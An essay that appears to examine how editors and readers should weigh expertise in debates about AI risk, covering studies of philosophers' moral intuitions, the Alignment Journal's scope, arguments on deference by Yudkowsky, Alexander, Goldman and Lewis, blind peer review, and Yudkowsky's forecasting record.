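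*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez 2025) used better data than their study a year earlier, drawing on records of 649,511 American undergraduates, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy. They compared students' results at the end of college after adjusting for their scores at the start. Philosophy majors ranked first of 57 subjects on the verbal section of the Graduate Record Examination, with an adjusted average of 573 against 540 for everyone else. They also ranked first on the law school admission test, which is mostly logic, though only by 157 to 155. On quantitative reasoning they ranked 30th.

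The adjustment is imperfect, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge, because the entrance test has no section on logic and some philosophy students may have been better at logic from the start. The students also reported their own scores, and they were undergraduates, so the study provides little direct evidence about professors. It still supports a modest version of what philosophers claim, that training in philosophy probably helps people follow and criticise arguments. There is no sign that it helps them with numbers.

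### Experiments on philosophers' judgment

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and asking what seems right to say about it. They call these immediate judgments intuitions. Experiments have found that ordinary people's intuitions change with details that should not matter, such as the order in which they read the cases. Some philosophers replied that their training protects them from this. They argued that the public's mistakes about ethics should not count against ethicists, just as the public's poor intuitions about infinite series do not count against mathematicians.

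Philosophers call this the expertise defence, and Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* separates two versions. Philosophers may have better intuitions than other people, or they may have equally unreliable ones but use them better, for instance by discarding the doubtful ones. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) set a demanding standard for the defence, requiring philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and less open to irrelevant influences. Critics have also doubted that a career in philosophy provides the feedback that builds expertise, because an ethicist has no way to learn from events that a judgment about an imaginary case was wrong, as a chess player soon learns that a move was bad.

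The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested the defence with the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. Many people think pushing is worse. The doctrine of double effect would explain why, since it holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. The order in which a reader sees the two cases cannot affect whether the doctrine is true.

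*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared philosophers with two other groups and found that the order in which people read moral cases affected their judgments by a similar amount in all three. The order also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first.

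The second study was larger and gave expertise a better chance to make a difference. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider how they would respond if the case were described differently. Instead of the Push case, some participants saw a Drop case, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor onto the track.

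| Who rated the two cases as morally equal | Switch read first | Switch read second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' judgments moved more than other philosophers' did, though the difference between the groups could be chance.

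Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. When the options described how many would die, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When the options described how many would be saved, 32 per cent did, although the outcomes were the same. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Neither the forced delay nor familiarity with the problems made these effects smaller, and people who claimed expertise or a settled opinion were no less affected. The earlier finding about principles did not recur, as 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second.

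Rini thought the 2012 results were odd. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should report the opinion she already has, whatever order the cases come in, even if that opinion was biased to begin with. The philosophers whose answers changed with the order therefore probably had no stable opinion, and careful philosophers do not build theories on unstable ones. Only 42 per cent of the philosophers, and 34 per cent of the ethicists, had shown an order effect on the doctrine.

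Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer part of this in the second study. They asked people whether their opinions had been stable beforehand, and the opinions of those who said yes shifted just as much. A defender can reply that few professionals like to admit on a questionnaire that their opinions wobble, but this would make it harder to decide whom to trust, since philosophers would then be unreliable about which of their own judgments are settled. Rini accepts that an individual philosopher cannot tell by introspection whether she is affected.

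Later work has been slightly more favorable to philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports a preregistered study of five framing effects in moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five, framing influenced both groups. The effect was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one case, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, only laypeople were significantly swayed by whether the question mentioned saving or killing. One of the two researchers conceded in the discussion below the article that this result would not survive a stricter statistical correction. The study also found no sign that people judge their own actions differently from a stranger's, a bias that Tobia and colleagues had reported in both philosophers and laypeople.

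These experiments suggest that a doctorate in philosophy gives at most slight protection against irrelevant influences on moral intuitions. They did not test whether philosophers could find flaws in arguments, which is the skill the critics of instrumental convergence were using.

### Objections, verdicts and premises

An editor can therefore treat a philosopher's objection differently from a philosopher's verdict. If Gallow points out that a bias is not a guarantee, readers can check the step themselves without trusting him. They have much less to check if an ethicist announces that human extinction would be no worse than the deaths it involved, and they should ask for the reasons, since ethicists' verdicts on imaginary cases can depend on which case came first. An editor who puts thought experiments to several philosophers can give them to each in a different order and see whether their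 answers change.

Philosophers have no special insight into empirical premises, such as whether companies will build agents that plan over months or whether safety training will hold up in unfamiliar settings. A philosopher who finds an invalid step in the argument for catastrophe and concludes that the risk is one in a thousand has trespassed, in Ballantyne's sense. The same limit applies to philosophers who are alarmed. Bostrom's thesis may be a good reason to look for power-seeking in AI systems, but people who study those systems have to determine how much of it there is.

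Some philosophers learn enough machine learning to judge experiments as well as logic. Their philosophy degree isn't evidence of this, but an editor can find out by asking them about an experiment.

### The Alignment Journal and philosophy

The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, had to make a decision of this kind in 2026. A reader of their announcement asked whether the journal would accept philosophy, including speculative work not yet clear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, because they belong to areas that lack both basic concepts and data.

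One of the organisers gave two reasons for caution. A journal can review a field properly only if it has a good editor in that field. And a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing work from fields with less objective criteria, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. The organiser admitted that judgments of importance are subjective in pure mathematics too, and that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that mattered. The organiser suggested that supporters of philosophy could help by listing papers the journal ought to want, and the reader proposed one by Yudkowsky on decision theory.

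The scope the Alignment Journal eventually announced is more welcoming than that exchange suggested. It covers moral philosophy, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), as well as decision theory and agent foundations (the theory of what it is to be an agent). An eligible paper may consist of "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal is unlikely for now to review papers on the ethics and governance of AI, and its editors will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

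Asking for precision is a good answer to the worry about softness, because referees can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without sharing the author's intuitions, in philosophy as in mathematics. The rule would admit Gallow's kind of criticism and exclude an essay that rests on the author's feeling about a thought experiment. It would also exclude much of the exploratory work the reader had in mind. Early writing on a subject that lacks concepts is often too vague to be wrong. Somebody has to do it, but a blog is probably a better place for it than a journal.

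The organiser's point about editors is harder to answer. At least six of the journal's eight senior editors work in computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics or neuroscience. They can recruit someone else to handle a particular paper, so a submission on metaethics might still reach a competent referee. But whoever picks that person will have to recognise competence in metaethics, which brings back Miller and Pinto's regress.

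### The equality test

Philosophical training is some evidence that a person can tell whether an argument about AI risk works. It is weak evidence that their moral verdicts are sound, and no evidence that they can judge the argument's empirical premises. A forum or panel that treats a philosophy degree as a qualification for all three is partly rewarding people for their status.

The public route is fairly open. Anyone can learn to argue well without a university, and the Alignment Journal's announcement lists no degree among its criteria, which are correctness, insight and value to alignment researchers. The journal does require authors to post a preprint with their names on it in a standard repository, such as PhilPapers for philosophy. This is more of a burden for someone who has only written on a forum under a pseudonym than for a professor.

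Whether philosophers without machine learning skills get the same hearing depends on what they offer. Gallow's objection got a reply in a technical paper that addressed its content, and objections like his changed the aim of a machine learning paper. Philosophers who offer their own estimates of the risk will find machine learning researchers less patient, with some justification. But researchers may dismiss the objection along with the estimate. An editor can prevent this by sending the two to different reviewers.

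Academic philosophers engage with writers from outside the universities more than one might expect, at least once those writers are well known. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, for example, lists a 2015 paper by Soares and his colleagues beside Bostrom's as a standard source for the argument it attacks. An unknown writer with an equally good argument can't count on the same attention. The Alignment Journal could test how it treats outsiders by hiding authors' names from the editors who decide which submissions go to review, then counting how many from people without a university post get through. The journal requires a signed preprint, which would make this harder because an editor could easily look up the author.

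People who fail the standard can still criticise it. The journal has invited proposals to change its scope, and the offer to consider a list of model philosophy papers was open to anyone. Philosophers have also let others examine their claim to expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman published their first study in *Mind & Language*, a journal that philosophers read, and hundreds of philosophers agreed to be tested in the second.

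## Judging the argument and ignoring the author

Readers can check Gallow's objection about biases and guarantees without knowing that he is a philosopher. Yudkowsky and the rationalists would like people to judge every argument this way, by its reasons, regardless of who gave them. This is on its face the most egalitarian standard, since a teenager and a professor who offer the same argument should get the same response. It is also the hardest for readers to apply, because they have to be able to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

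### Why a good argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Someone who hears only the claims should believe the geologist. But suppose both then give full, equally good technical cases, with references that check out. Yudkowsky thinks the geologist then keeps at best a minor advantage with a listener who can follow the cases. A speaker's authority adds little once the listener knows the arguments in full, although someone who knows only the speaker's authority would still want to hear the arguments.

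He explains the difference with the example of a lawn sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians describe this by saying that the sprinkler screens off the night.

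Yudkowsky thinks that truth, arguments and expert opinion form the same kind of chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts notice them and come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is evidence that good arguments exist, which is evidence that the claim is true. For someone who already knows how good the arguments are, the expert's belief drops out:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

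Once the argument is known, the expert's opinion does not change the probability that the claim is true. This conclusion is convenient for a self-taught writer, but by the same reasoning, that is no reason to doubt it.

### What happens when the reader makes mistakes

The equation holds for a reader who knows how strong the argument is. Imagine 500 true claims and 500 false ones, each with an argument in its favour. The argument is strong for 400 of the true claims and 100 of the false ones. A reader who can always recognise a strong argument should raise her estimate that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.8 when she finds one, because 400 of the 500 claims with strong arguments are true.

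If an expert endorses 90 per cent of strong arguments and 10 per cent of weak ones, he endorses 450 of the 500 claims with strong arguments. Of those 450, 360 are true and 90 are false. The proportion that are true is still 0.8, so his endorsement gives her no new information, as Yudkowsky says.

Suppose instead that she judges the strength of an argument correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Among the true claims, she recognises 240 of the 400 strong arguments and mistakes 40 of the 100 weak ones for strong, which makes 280. Among the false claims, she recognises 60 of the 100 strong arguments and mistakes 160 of the 400 weak ones for strong, which makes 220. Of the 500 arguments that look strong to her, 280 support true claims, so an argument that looks strong should raise her confidence in its claim only from 0.5 to 0.56.

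The expert's opinion is now useful evidence. Among the true claims, he endorses 216 of the 240 with strong arguments and 4 of the 40 with weak ones. Among the false claims, he endorses 54 of the 60 with strong arguments and 16 of the 160 with weak ones. He therefore endorses 220 true claims and 70 false ones, so his endorsement should move her probability that a claim is true to about 0.76.

| What the reader knows | True claims | False claims | Probability that the claim is true |
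|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| The argument is strong | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| The argument is strong, and the expert endorses it | 360 | 90 | 0.80 |
| The argument seems strong to her (right 60% of the time) | 280 | 220 | 0.56 |
| It seems strong to her, and the expert endorses it | 220 | 70 | 0.76 |
| It seems strong to her, and the expert rejects it | 60 | 150 | 0.29 |

Her own reading adds very little. If she had skipped the argument and asked only the expert, her confidence would have been 0.74. If she liked the argument and the expert rejected it, her confidence should be 0.29, lower than when she started. A reader like this who ignores authority on principle discards most of the information available to her.

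Yudkowsky allows for some of this. His listener has to know enough to follow the technical arguments, because otherwise the speaker is only "uttering mystical syllables". An early commenter objected that few fields offer full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate the arguments give authority too much credit, and that it is generally wiser to rely more on the arguments. Seventeen years later, another commenter replied that popular cranks are good debaters whose audiences wrongly believe they know enough to judge. Like a proof, an argument can fail because of a single flaw, which somebody who checks only part of it may miss.

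The later commenter has the stronger argument. Readers who pick the right side 60 per cent of the time can easily believe they do so 90 per cent of the time, as Ballantyne's trespassers tend to. But readers can test themselves. An editor could collect twenty old disputes in machine learning that experiments have since settled, read what each side wrote at the time, and count how often she picks the side that turned out to be right.

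### What the argument leaves out

Someone who judges arguments perfectly can still judge only the arguments and evidence she has seen. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know about counterevidence, and that a reader cannot account for this just by hearing the evidence they considered. The strength of a step in an argument may also depend on an intuition that took thirty years to acquire. He therefore thinks people should believe a statement about probability slightly more readily from E. T. Jaynes, an authority on the subject, than from Yudkowsky himself. He calls the difference slight because a better argument can easily outweigh it, and mentions that he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

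Ignoring the author matters little in algebra, because everything relevant is on the page. But when the Cumbrian farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, their experience was nearly all the evidence there was, and a scientist who ignored who they were would have had almost nothing to assess. Staff at AI companies are sometimes in the farmers' position. When Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, he may be drawing on experiments that Anthropic has not published, or only on public arguments. An interviewer should ask him which. If he is using only public arguments, readers who can follow them need not rely on his job title.

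In the comments, Yudkowsky also made an exception to his own advice for global warming. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that people who check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust. Some parts of the argument about AI risk can be checked like algebra, such as the step from a bias to a guarantee. But whether safety training will hold up in unfamiliar settings is more like the climate question, because it depends on many experiments of uneven quality. Someone who reads three of them will probably form a worse opinion than someone who asks a person who has read three hundred.

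Writers also choose which arguments to show. Suppose a writer thinks of five independent arguments for a claim, each with the same chance of being strong as before, and publishes a strong one. If the claim is true, he will almost certainly have one to publish. If it is false, he will still have one 67 per cent of the time. A reader who recognises strong arguments perfectly, and knows how he chose, should therefore raise her probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to only 0.6, not 0.8. So she still needs to know whether the author tells readers about arguments that did not work.

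Sometimes the counterarguments to a view do not exist yet. In the early 2000s, some writers argued for a fast take-off, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to something far greater. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that great confidence in a fast take-off would have been unreasonable then, because the case had significant gaps and its supporters had not dealt with many possible objections. When other people later published arguments for a slow take-off, a number of readers became more sympathetic to that view, though the post does not say that the slow view has won. Someone in 2005 could have judged every available argument correctly and still been far too confident.

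### Arguments that persuade whether or not they are true

In September 2026 Scott Alexander wanted Steven Pinker to answer his arguments, but thirteen years earlier he had defended refusing to be moved by arguments at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in *Ages in Chaos*, and finding him obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which were devastating, and the rebuttals to those, which convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times as he read on.

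Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after he read other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive, but their theories could not all be true, since Noah's flood cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning about the Near East, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore any argument against them, however good it sounded.

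Alexander says the correct Bayesian response for a reader who can't tell strong arguments from weak ones is to keep her prior belief. Suppose she considers 1,000 claims, half of them true, and judges the strength of the arguments correctly half the time. She will find the argument strong for 250 true claims and 250 false ones, so finding an argument strong should leave her probability at 0.5. He says he trusts his own reason in most cases, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks that for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy.

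Sceptics about AI risk can use Alexander's argument against him. The case that AI could cause human extinction is long and clever, reaches a startling conclusion, and appeals to many people who could not say whether its technical steps are right. But Alexander could defer to archaeologists because they agree that Velikovsky was wrong, whereas a reader who gives up on judging the arguments about AI finds experts divided, with Hinton on one side and LeCun on the other. The advice is then to keep one's prior beliefs, which are a large part of what people disagree about, so someone who has always thought human extinction too absurd to discuss will keep thinking so and consider that prudent.

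Alexander also admits that this helplessness has a drawback. People who never learn it are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A group without them would be the community Longino worries about, in which nobody questions a shared assumption.

His experience with Velikovsky suggests a test. An editor can read the best case for a claim and then the best case against it, and switch the order for the next claim. If she keeps agreeing with whichever case she read last, the order is swaying her, as it swayed many of the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested on trolley cases. She should then stop judging arguments on that subject and look for someone better able to judge them.

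### Choosing between experts without being one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice who will remain a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals (including credentials) from people who can judge experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

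Novices usually cannot judge the arguments directly, because only specialists can check most of the premises. Goldman thinks novices can still learn from how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never rebuts anything in return, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is much warier of quickness and smoothness, which coached witnesses and skilled debaters can fake.

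A reader of the exchange between Pinker and Alexander who knows no machine learning could list each man's claims and mark the ones the other has answered. This takes more work than judging by tone but is much more reliable. It can still mislead her, because a debater who makes twenty bad claims will leave his opponent unable to answer them all, and she needs some knowledge of the subject to tell whether a reply meets a point or only mentions it. Novices therefore need a little expertise to use Goldman's method, but less than they would need to settle the dispute themselves.

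Counting the experts on each side seems easier. Goldman warns against doing it blindly, with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If H is the claim, X the guru and Y a follower, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A second expert, Y, adds evidence to the view of a first expert, X, only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so even a thousand followers add nothing. Suppose X is right 80 per cent of the time and a reader starts by giving X's claim a probability of 0.5. Hearing X's view raises it to 0.8. A second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent would raise it to 0.94, but a follower would leave it at 0.8. Goldman gives two ways a second opinion can add evidence. Y may have reached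 it by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may have listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had missed.

Many prominent researchers on AI risk came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing, but that does not mean they copied his estimates. If they have since tested the arguments and would have said so had the arguments failed, their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are sound. An editor can ask each of them what evidence might have changed their mind and whether they looked for it. She should ask the sceptics the same questions, since they too can repeat one another.

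Even independent endorsers can add only so much when they all judge the same argument. In the example of the 1,000 claims, a second expert as good as the first would move a 60 per cent reader only to about 79 per cent, and no number of experts could take her past 80 per cent, because they judge only whether the argument is strong, and one strong argument in five supports a false claim. Many endorsements of Bostrom's reasoning are therefore worth less than separate evidence from a few people, such as an experiment on how models behave when somebody tries to switch them off.

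Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests are harder to use as a guide on AI risk, because people have accused AI companies' staff of being paid both to reassure and to alarm.

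Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Experts who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Predictions of extinction can't be checked this way, so track records on smaller questions have to stand in. Goldman concludes that his results are cause for "neither elation nor gloom", which seems about right.

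### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis, who was then working on catastrophic biological risks, went much further than Goldman. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that on nearly every question people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of one other equally capable person, and far less than that of the experts. Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the plausible experts on the question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, people should have little confidence in any answer.

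Lewis's argument starts with two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at forming accurate beliefs and disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their reasons, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 0.6, since he has no grounds to favour either of them. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should also say 0.6, because the correct answer cannot depend on which person you are. If Adam moves back towards 0.8 because his reasons are good, he counts them twice, since the average already includes them.

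The 1,000 claims are consistent with both Lewis and Yudkowsky, though the two seem to contradict each other. If the reader judges arguments as well as the expert, correctly 90 per cent of the time, and they disagree about one, she should go back to exactly 0.5, which is meeting him in the middle. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she should mostly follow him, and if she is never wrong, she should ignore him. Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree about how well readers judge arguments, which depends on the reader and the claim. Lewis thinks people overestimate their own judgment. His example is someone who learns in an introductory economics course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, when economists, who all took that course, are deeply divided on the question. "We can always just turn it off" may be a similar argument about AI.

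A familiar objection is that modesty refutes itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should defer to them and stop being modest. A commenter on a summary of the essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, raised this objection and added that calls for modesty in the middle of an argument often feel like trolling. Lewis admits he has no full answer. He would be modest about everything except modesty, an exception he calls inelegant, and points out that other theories have similar trouble when applied to themselves.

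The more practical difficulty is finding the experts. Lewis's example is somebody in the early 1940s who asks whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Specialists in explosives would have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Anyone asking about AI risk is in the same position. The surveys of superforecasters, publishing researchers and safety leaders gave answers from 1 to 25 per cent to slightly different questions. A modest reader has to decide how much weight to give each group, which takes judgment about the subject itself. Lewis concedes that his method gets harder here. It still has some use, since no weighted average of these groups' answers would be 99 per cent or one in a million.

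Averaging estimates can also lose information. In a puzzle that Lewis takes from Hal Finney, two coins have both landed heads, and two people have each seen one of them. Asked for the probability that both are heads, each says 0.5. Once they hear each other's answers, they know it is 1, since anyone who had seen tails would have said 0. Averaging their answers would have given 0.5. People who disagree about AI risk should therefore exchange reasons before they average their estimates, because they may have different evidence.

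A community in which everyone defers also learns slowly. A commenter under Lewis's essay described unpublished simulations in which people took turns guessing a cow's weight, each mixing what they saw with the average guess so far. The more weight they gave to the average, the longer the crowd took to approach the right answer. Lewis has a good reply, that people should keep one estimate based on the evidence "by my lights" and another, all things considered, that also allows for other people's views. They should publish the first, so that others can combine it without counting anyone twice, and act on the second.

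He also suggests a way to test a new argument that its proponent thinks the experts have missed. The proponent and a sceptic agree to hire an expert to read it. The sceptic pays if the expert's opinion changes substantially, and otherwise the proponent pays. An editor who is often told that the establishment has overlooked a decisive point could propose this test.

Lewis's harshest remarks are about effective altruists and rationalists. He thinks they preach independence of mind but in practice agree with a small set of "thought leaders" to a degree "approaching fawning obeisance". He offers this as an impression and names nobody. If he is right, these communities recommend ignoring the author more often than they do it.

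### Hiding the author's name

Readers cannot easily ignore an author once they have seen the name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured the effect with a real submission to a finance journal. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, wrote the submission and also helped to run the study. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

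The team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper, naming Smith, a laureate, or Inoua, a novice, or nobody. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5 per cent agreed to review it, against 30.7 per cent of those who saw no name and 28.5 per cent of those who saw Inoua's. People who agree to review a laureate might differ from people who agree to review a novice, so the team then took reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name and gave them one of three versions of the paper at random. Of these reviewers, 23 per cent recommended rejection when shown only Smith's name, 48 per cent when shown no name and 65 per cent when shown only Inoua's.

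The reviewers were being sensible in one way. A reader who is unsure of her own judgment should give some weight to a Nobel prize, and Smith's record might be evidence about things a reviewer cannot check, such as whether he handled the data carefully. But the editor already knew who Smith was. She asked for independent readings, and the reviewers mixed his reputation into their verdicts so that she could not separate it out. Goldman's condition explains why this made the verdicts less useful to her, since a reviewer who likes a paper because of its author would probably have liked it even if it were wrong. In Lewis's terms, the reviewers reported an all-things-considered opinion when the editor needed one based on the paper alone. This was a single paper in a single field, and nobody knows which of the verdicts it deserved.

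Tomkins and colleagues (2017) ran a larger experiment at a leading computer science conference. According to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, four people reviewed each of 500 papers, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. *The present and future of peer review* reports that reviewers who could see the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. AI safety researchers publish at conferences of this kind, so this experiment is closer to their situation than one at a finance journal.

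Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analysed a compromise that a theoretical computer science conference tried that year. Reviewers wrote their first review without seeing the authors' names, then learned the names and could revise it. Most said they did not know who the authors were and could not guess. After the names appeared, 7.1 per cent of reviews changed their overall score, and the changes had almost no relation to the rank of the authors' universities. Perhaps names influence reviewers less once they have committed to a judgement in writing, or perhaps theorists never relied on names much because they can check a proof. Shah's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

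The evidence for hiding authors' names is limited. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that controlled experiments are rare, partly because journals forbid authors to submit the same paper to several places at once, and that the results conflict. The paper that describes the Tomkins experiment found only weak signs of bias in its own study of abstracts. Names probably matter most where quality is hardest to judge, which includes much of the writing on AI risk.

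Hiding names is easy for an editor, at least when the author has not already posted the work under their name. She can remove the name, ask reviewers for a verdict with reasons, and only then consider whether the author is likely to know something that is not in the submission.

### The equality test

Ignoring the author removes position, money and connections from the decision by design, which relying on degrees or job titles does not. People are then judged on their ability to make a case on paper, which is close to the ability to contribute. But the two abilities differ in people like the Cumbrian farmers, who know things they cannot set out as an argument, and in fluent writers who know very little.

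Anyone with an internet connection can take this route by posting an argument, under a pseudonym if they like. Succeeding takes time, though, and people have very unequal amounts of it. To find out whether an argument is original, a newcomer may have to read a good many of the millions of words that Collier had read. A researcher at a non-profit institute does this reading during working hours, while a nurse on night shifts does it instead of sleeping.

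Most of the discussion is in English, and readers may mark down a good argument because the prose is awkward. Writers could ask an AI model to polish their English, but LessWrong restricts AI-written posts. Background can count against someone even when their English is perfect. *The present and future of peer review* cites a comparison in which reviewers of medical conference abstracts who could see names favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* summarises an experiment in which clinicians scored the same research about 4.5 points higher for relevance, on a 100-point scale, when it seemed to come from a richer country. Their scores for the strength of its evidence differed by only 1.35 points, which could be chance. Hiding the source would prevent this bias, but readers would still see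 the awkward prose.

Each community also has a style it takes seriously. Forum writers like numbered premises and explicit probabilities, machine learning researchers want experiments and dislike essays about paperclips, and philosophers expect a writer to know the existing objections. People can mistake an author's unfamiliarity with the style for weakness in the argument. A moderator who suspects this can restate the argument in the community's style, ask the author whether the restatement is fair, and let members judge the restated version.

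In practice, this standard does worst at giving everyone an equal hearing. People can judge an argument on its merits only after reading it, and they decide what to read largely by the author's name. Reviewing is a professional duty, yet when Huber and colleagues invited researchers to review a paper, about a third more agreed when the named author was a laureate than when it was a novice. A forum or newsletter could set aside some of its reading for submissions that an editor picks without seeing names. The editor would still have to choose by skimming, but unknown writers would have a chance.

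Anyone can criticise an argument, even someone whose own arguments have failed. Challenging the standard of judging only the argument is harder, because rationalists will expect someone who thinks clever arguments are a poor guide to the truth to make a clever argument for that view. Alexander managed it, but most people who feel the same way say only that they are sure there is a mistake and cannot find it, and forum members will give them no credit for that. Their doubt may come from something they have seen, as it would for a software engineer who has watched many impressive demonstrations fail in use. A moderator can ask what they saw, and other members can then assess the answer.

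## Self-taught and pseudonymous researchers judged by their record

Someone who cannot judge an argument can still look up what its author argued ten years ago and see how it turned out. Goldman thought this record might be a novice's best evidence for choosing between experts. It matters most for writers without a degree and for those who use a lasting pseudonym, whose degrees readers cannot check.

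A record can consist of useful work, predictions, or both. A method for looking inside a neural network is useful if other people can apply it, and they usually find out within months whether they can. Predictions can't be judged until it's clear whether they came true. Some people have an excellent record of one kind and a poor record of the other, and their admirers tend to cite the better one.

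### From a forum post to a job

Most people who work on AI safety have degrees. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on conversations with eleven of them, reports that all had studied a scientific or technical subject at college. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes, and almost all the others had a doctorate or were working towards one. John Wentworth, one of the eleven, spent five years as a data scientist, left his job in 2018 and got a grant to study how minds form abstractions.

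People without a doctorate usually gain authority in steps. They publish something, a stranger uses or tests it, other people hear about it, and eventually an employer or foundation pays them to do more. The stranger's test is the best evidence of ability, because jobs and invitations also depend on whom a person knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his small team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows than a random person from the internet.

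### Yudkowsky's mixed record

Eliezer Yudkowsky never attended high school or university. His authority comes from more than twenty years of writing about the dangers of AI, from the researchers he drew into the field, and from academics who took up his ideas. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on AI discusses his work on "friendly AI". All this is good evidence that he had important ideas early. But he also wants people to accept his estimate that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone, and accepting it calls for a record of sound estimates.

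*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* examines Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought someone would almost certainly misuse it to destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. That year his institute also promoted a new programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems that no other language realistically could. The team never built the AI, and according to the post, the institute greatly oversold the language.

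Yudkowsky's best-known predictions come from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code. He thought it at least plausible that such a system, once it had nanotechnology, would raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. The leading AI companies now need enormous amounts of both, so the prediction about a small team looks wrong, although nobody yet knows how fast an AI could improve itself. Hanson did not foresee modern machine learning either, and Yudkowsky has claimed that his own views have held up better than Hanson's.

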